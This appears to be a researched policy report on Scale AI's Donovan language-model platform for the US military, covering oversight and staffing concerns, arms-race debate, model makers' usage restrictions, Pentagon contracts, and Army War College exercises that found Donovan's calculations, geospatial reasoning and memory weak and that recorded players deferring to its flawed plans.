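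More data would not always help, since some events are rare and enemies hide what they are doing. The way a system presents its findings can make this worse. A stated 90% chance of an uprising sounds like knowledge of the future, whereas an officer who reads that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs can ask how many cases there were and whether this one is similar.

Probasco and colleagues also warn that organizations may use faster software as a reason to cut staff and expect more decisions from those who remain. They cite reporting on Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli targeting systems. According to those reports, the military used both as decision aids with extensive oversight before October 2023, but then its policy changed and people stopped reviewing each result. Donovan is a different kind of product, but the example shows how an organization can remove human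 oversight without changing the software.

Their five recommendations therefore all concern people. Commanders should set criteria for when to use a system and when to stop. They should also train and qualify its operators, keep recertifying the units that use it, appoint AI safety officers, and record incidents so that others can learn from them. Scale had launched Donovan as a product that needed no training. The authors think decision-support systems may improve decisions if people use them carefully.

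Tadross told DefenseScoop that avoiding such models would be riskier for the military than adopting them carefully. He may well be right, since a slow headquarters can also get people killed by missing a warning buried in its reports. But he was comparing careful adoption with no adoption, while critics mainly worry about hasty adoption. He also hoped for a smaller headquarters staff that decides faster, which is close to what Probasco and colleagues warn about.

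Wang took a similar position in the CSIS interview. He placed Scale between people who would never deploy AI and people who would deploy it everywhere, and said the Pentagon should move very quickly but with the right tests. He said the heavy manual work in today's military processes was not necessarily the problem: "The problem is speed." He also hoped AI agents would move government from "human is the loop" to "human is on the loop", where people supervise a process instead of carrying it out. That remark was about civilian government, so it doesn't establish his policy for warfare.

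### The arms-race objection

Lucy Suchman, a retired Lancaster University professor who studies military AI, made a different objection in the 2023 Washington Post profile carried by Stars and Stripes. In an arms race, she said, each side justifies its own weapons by pointing to the other's, and the cycle keeps intensifying. Wang acknowledged the risks of rushing AI into battle and said it would always need rigorous testing first. Testing is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI will fail, but it doesn't answer Suchman's objection, because a weapon that works well could alarm a rival even more than one that doesn't.

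Wang's main answer to her is that the United States is competing with China. He told the House that the Chinese government would spend about three times as much on AI that year as the American government. His Senate statement put the figures at $14.75 billion for China and $5.5 billion for the United States, a ratio of about 2.7. He thought that China would use the technology for repression, as it had used facial recognition against the Uyghurs, and that American restraint would give China the lead.

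He was less consistent about language models, the technology in Donovan. At the House hearing he told one member that the United States had "clearly raced ahead" and another that the contest was a "jump ball". In December he wrote that America led but China was following fast. By May 2025 he considered the leading Chinese models on par with the American ones, so that warning had held up well. He added that the Chinese military had signed more than 81 contracts with AI companies the previous year.

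Those contracts support Wang's claim that the competitor is real, but they are also what the cycle Suchman describes would produce. Their disagreement depends on whether China would slow down if the United States did. Neither offered evidence on that, and Wang's spending figures don't show how China would respond.

Another criticism accepts Wang's goal of American strength. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that unreliable AI in defense systems could cause deadly mistakes and give adversaries weaknesses to exploit. If so, lowering safety standards to win the race could leave the United States weaker. Wang could accept much of this. In *Win the AI War*, his January 2025 letter to President Trump, he asked for federal testing standards as part of a plan to beat China. The remaining dispute is whether anyone would delay a deployment if the tests were unfinished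 or the results were poor.

### Limits set by the model makers

Donovan's users may also face limits from the companies whose models it hosts. The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI banned the use of its technology for "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when it deleted those words. It kept a rule against using its service to harm people or develop weapons. A spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* said the company wanted principles easier to remember and apply, but would not say whether the rule against harm excluded military use in general. A week after the change, news emerged that OpenAI was working on software for the Pentagon, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

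Meta dropped its ban on military use of Llama for American defense agencies on 4 November 2024, the day Scale announced Defense Llama. DefenseScoop reported that day that officials were already using the model on classified networks, and that Scale had spent the past year developing it. Scale had therefore built a military version of Llama while Meta's public terms still forbade it. Meta may have given permission privately, since it named Scale as a partner in the new policy. An early Donovan product page listed models from OpenAI and Meta, but Scale did not explain there how its military customers could use them under the makers' rules.

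A company that makes a model may not know how its partners are selling it. Poulson reported that Microsoft had pitched OpenAI's models to the US Space Force as a way to analyze images and video for surveillance. OpenAI replied that it had not been involved and that its policies prohibited using its tools to injure people or develop weapons. On an isolated classified network, a developer would find it even harder to see whether users were following its rules.

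By 2026 the Pentagon was objecting to any such limits. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its models in mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on being able to use the models for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply-chain risk. By September it had moved about 90% of the classified work it did with Anthropic's models to other suppliers, Vincent reported. A federal appeals court upheld the designation later that month, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

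The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, concluded that the department should never have relied on a single model. That conclusion favors platforms like Donovan, which Scale advertises as "model agnostic", meaning that customers can choose their model supplier. Customers who dislike one supplier's restrictions can switch to another, so a limit that applied to everything on Donovan would have to come from Scale, the Pentagon or the law.

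## Where Donovan has been used, and what tests found

Scale named the XVIII Airborne Corps as Donovan's first user, but very little public evidence shows what the corps did with it after the launch. The planning exercises that Wang mentioned to the House in July 2023 may have involved the corps. The corps' better-documented work with AI used a different product, the Maven Smart System, and Maven's results are easily mistaken for Donovan's.

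### The corps and Maven

Palantir makes Maven, which combines data from many sources, identifies possible targets and passes them to a unit that can strike them. In August 2024 Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, described how Maven had changed the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Passing a target digitally took 743 minutes in the first exercise, in December 2020, and less than a minute by the time he spoke. He also said a person could override the AI "if the AI starts to stray". The MeriTalk (2024) report of his remarks doesn't mention Donovan.

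The corps' most famous result is that 20 people did targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the Iraq war in 2003. *Beyond Targeting*, a Georgetown University study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), attributes this to Maven. The corps had reached that figure by 2022, the year before Scale launched Donovan, so Donovan almost certainly did not contribute. Some of the gain may also come from other changes in technology and organization over those 19 years.

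In the summer of 2024, Army reservists spent two weeks working with the XVIII Airborne Corps on using LLMs to automate an assessment from public information (Chlosta, 2024, *75th USARIC AI Team partners with XVIII Airborne Corps during Code-a-Thon 24*). That doesn't show that the corps was using Donovan. When the corps held another Scarlet Dragon exercise in December 2025, participants shared targeting data through Maven, the Department of War reported.

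### Other users

The fullest list of Donovan's users is in the March 2024 presentation to special operations staff that Poulson published. In it, Scale AI sorted them by the sensitivity of the network they worked on:

- Controlled but unclassified: the CDAO, the Joint Staff, and US Customs and Border Protection.
- Secret: the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, Africa Command, European Command, Northern Command, and US Air Forces in Europe.
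- Top secret: the National Air and Space Intelligence Center, marked "in progress".

It is odd that Scale's list of Donovan customers, ten months after the launch, left out the XVIII Airborne Corps, the product's first and best-known user. The omission doesn't prove that the corps had stopped using Donovan, because Scale may have listed only some customers, or the corps may have had access through another office's licenses.

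Scale wrote on the same slide that Donovan was "deployed at every classification", although deployment to the only top-secret user was still in progress. Perhaps Scale had installed the software but the center's staff had not started using it. Scale did not say how many people used Donovan at any of the nine organizations, or what they used it for. Customs and Border Protection is a civilian agency, so the Pentagon's ethical principles do not bind it.

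The Pentagon also tried Donovan in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a series run by the CDAO in which military commands test AI and data-sharing tools. OODA Loop, summarizing a July 2023 Bloomberg report, said that the Pentagon was testing five language models it had not named, and that Scale had identified Donovan as one of them. Air Force Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer called an early test of a language model "highly successful" but didn't say which model it was.

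In early 2024 the same program ran a better test, described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans in latest GIDE 9*. One team of staff officers planned supply movements with generative AI and another used the traditional process. The judges did not know which team had written which plan, so their opinion of AI could not affect their scores. Strohmeyer said the technology had a lot of value for certain tasks but that people should treat its output as a first draft. The article doesn't report the scores or name the product, so Scale can't claim this result for Donovan either.

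The evidence that Marine Corps University used Donovan is weaker. Tadross said Scale's experiments there had contributed to Defense Llama, but this doesn't show that students or staff used Donovan. Outside government, the Futures Lab at CSIS announced that it would use Donovan to analyze large collections of national security data. CSIS also publishes research on military AI, so the partnership is relevant to readers of that research.

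### What the contracts pay for

Scale's Pentagon contracts have grown quickly, but they contain little information about Donovan. The only large sum with a stated purpose is for data work.

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a prototype for planning large military operations. According to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the system would combine language models from Scale and Microsoft with data-sharing software from Anduril, a weapons and software company. It would help draft plans and compare them in simulated war games, first at Indo-Pacific Command and European Command. The government did not disclose the funding. The article doesn't mention Donovan, so the Thunderforge award doesn't prove that Scale sold Donovan to the military.

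Scale promised that Thunderforge's tools would be "always under human oversight", which it had not promised for Donovan when it launched that product. NBC San Diego noted that the Defense Innovation Unit did not highlight human oversight but mentioned speed or a synonym eight times in its own release. Scale's phrase does not specify what the overseer would do.

That August, Scale AI (2025) announced an Army contract worth up to $99 million over five years for data labeling, testing, engineering support and its software products, including Donovan. *W911QX25DA011*, the award's record in the HigherGov contract database, describes it as support for the Army Research Laboratory. By January 2026 the Army had committed about $2.3 million, or 2% of the maximum. The $249 million figure that Scale announced for a 2022 award was also far larger than the money committed.

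The CDAO agreement of September 2025 had a ceiling of $100 million over five years. Axios' *Scale AI strikes deal with Pentagon* (2025) reported that the agreement's first project committed $40.7 million to preparing the department's data for AI. Donovan was one of three products that customers could order under the agreement, according to Harris's post on Scale's blog, *From Prototype to Production* (2025).

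Scale and the CDAO raised the contract's ceiling to $500 million in May 2026. Bloomberg's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) quoted Tadross saying that the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the original contract. This suggests real demand, since buyers had apparently used most of a five-year spending limit in eight months. But Harris (2026), in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million*, lists image-recognition work, decision support and data operations among the orders without saying how much went to each, so Donovan's share could be large or very small.

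Under this agreement, any part of the department can order from Scale without holding a new competition. This lets a headquarters get Donovan quickly, and perhaps at a better price. It also removes one point at which someone would have had to compare Donovan with a rival product.

### The Army War College war game

The most detailed public account of Donovan's performance comes from the Army War College, which trains senior officers. In late May 2025, its Center for Strategic Leadership used Donovan in a weeklong, secret-level war game with staff officers who work on the defense of North America. William Barry and Blair Wilcox described the game in an issue paper, *Centaur in Training*. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) summarized three weaknesses that limited Donovan's use for planning.

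Donovan could not reliably calculate. When users asked how long a force would take to move, it guessed from its database instead of calculating. It also lacked geospatial reasoning, the ability to work with distances, routes and positions, which made its movement tables even less reliable. It could not recall earlier exchanges unless its users deliberately managed this, so it learned little from them during the week.

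An invented example shows how these weaknesses could produce a wrong answer with perfectly good citations. Suppose 240 vehicles must travel 180 km at an average of 30 km/h, and a damaged bridge on the way can take only one vehicle a minute, or 60 an hour. Ignoring rest stops, the time until the last vehicle arrives is the driving time plus the wait at the bridge:

T = d/v + (n − 1)/r = 180/30 + 239/60 ≈ 6 + 4 = 10 hours

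Here d is the distance, v the speed, n the number of vehicles and r the number that can cross per hour. Suppose Donovan answers that the move will take six hours, citing one document for the distance and another for the speed. Both citations and the division are correct, but after six hours only the first vehicle has arrived. The commander would expect the whole force four hours too early.

To get this right, Donovan would have to identify that the bridge is on the route, retain the limit if an officer mentioned it the day before, and calculate the delay. The War College found it weak at all three, and an officer who checked only the citations would miss such errors.

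Developers can solve the arithmetic problem by having the model send the numbers to an ordinary program, which does the calculation the same way every time. Around the launch, Scale said Donovan could use other tools, so it is unclear why, two years later, it was still estimating movement times rather than calculating them. The version on the classified network may not have had the right tool.

Donovan's performance did not improve, which Wilcox and Pfaff blame on the funding rules. GIDE paid for the licenses, but under that arrangement the government could not pay Scale to develop the software further. They add that companies find it hard to get useful feedback from military users, and that commercial incentives favor products with the widest possible market, which a movement calculator for Army planners does not have.

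This explains why the Army didn't pay for repairs, but not why Scale, which by Wang's account had paid for Donovan's development, didn't make them at its own expense. The obstacle may be smaller now because, according to Harris, units can order short engineering projects for particular missions under the CDAO agreement. A headquarters could presumably order the missing calculator that way.

Wilcox and Pfaff don't report how many questions the officers asked, how often Donovan was wrong, or whether it saved anyone time, so their findings can't show whether Donovan was useful overall. But the war game did reveal tasks that Donovan should not have been doing, including movement planning, a basic task for a headquarters.

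### Two exercises in July 2025

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two more War College exercises, in which Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. These exercises reveal more about the people using Donovan.

In a Pacific war game on 18 July, the organizers discouraged one team from using AI at the outset because of lessons from the earlier experiment. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources, and the players realized this only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

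This is a clear example of automation bias, since the player already had evidence that the plan was wrong. A team can also become attached to a colleague's bad plan, and one remark can't show whether Donovan made the problem worse. The players eventually caught the mistake, but they had half an hour to do so, which they might not have in a headquarters that had adopted Donovan to save time.

In the other exercise, on 1 July, students training as Army strategists had to recommend an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply follow it. But neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the facilitator thought essential.

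The exercise shows that Donovan did not make up for the students' failure to consider China and Taiwan, which an experienced person noticed. Wilcox and Metcalf go too far in concluding that generative AI cannot reason about situations without precedent, and that no amount of prompting would overcome this. GPT-4o's training data must have contained a great deal about China and Taiwan, so the subject was hardly unprecedented, and the students missed it too. They also don't report asking Donovan which regional issues the proposal had left out, which would have been an easy way to test the claim.

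The paper calls this evidence anecdotal. Wilcox also helped write all three accounts of the War College's work, so they are not independent of one another. GPT-4o was already more than a year old, so a newer model might well have avoided both mistakes. The deference is harder to fix with a better model, because people have more reason to trust software that is usually right and may check it less.

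### The promise of a faster air tasking cycle

Three years after Scale claimed that Donovan could cut the air tasking cycle to hours, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco still describe a 72-hour cycle and present shortening it as an opportunity. They examined the Air Force's publicly known tools and found none that appeared to manage the whole process with AI. They acknowledge that secret systems may exist, but there is no public evidence that anyone has cut the cycle to hours, as Scale advertised.

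Their study also explains why a language model alone would not be enough. During the cycle, planners agree on a list of targets, choose weapons, assign aircraft and crews, and write the orders. Much of the time saved would come from a shared database of targets and from scheduling software like the kind FedEx and UPS use to assign huge numbers of packages to vehicles. Assigning aircraft could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. Under their proposal, language models would do narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of the orders that allies may see, and experienced people would still choose the weapons. Donovan's strengths are searching documents and drafting text, which are a small part of this work.

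The main obstacle is access to data. For example, a target might require missiles that only specially qualified crews may use. Even if a squadron has enough suitable aircraft and available pilots, software can't schedule the mission without data on whether those pilots are qualified, and that information may exist only in the squadron's own files. Other units keep what planners need in slides and homemade spreadsheets, and are often reluctant to share it.

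Jeans and Cai's sources said Scale did not have access to the corps' air tasking orders. Even if Scale had had access, the corps could not have shortened the cycle by itself, because air operations centers produce the orders and depend on information from many flying units.

A faster cycle could make strikes safer in one respect, because planners would share a database. At present, a planner with an outdated spreadsheet might leave a target on the list after someone else has moved it to the no-strike list. But *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* warns about cutting staff, and the hours saved on scheduling would help most if planners spent some of them checking the targets.

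### Donovan's place as Maven spreads

By early 2026 every combatant command had licenses for Maven, including the three on Scale's 2024 list of Donovan users. A license doesn't show how much a command uses the software, but in 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency put the number of active users at 20,000. Scale gave no comparable figure for Donovan when it announced its Pentagon agreements. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a license giving all Marines access to Maven. Several senior headquarters now brief their commanders from it instead of making slides.

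Maven's spread probably makes it harder for Donovan to become the main system in a headquarters. Maven already brings together much of the live data that Donovan would need, and officers may prefer to ask questions in the program they already use. But the two can coexist. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven, was on Scale's list of Donovan users in 2024, and an analyst with thousands of reports to read has different needs from an officer tracking targets.

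Donovan also competes with other AI tools for simpler writing tasks. Wilcox and Pfaff disclose that they used Google's Gemini, through the Pentagon's own generative AI website, to write the lightly edited abstract of their article about Donovan.
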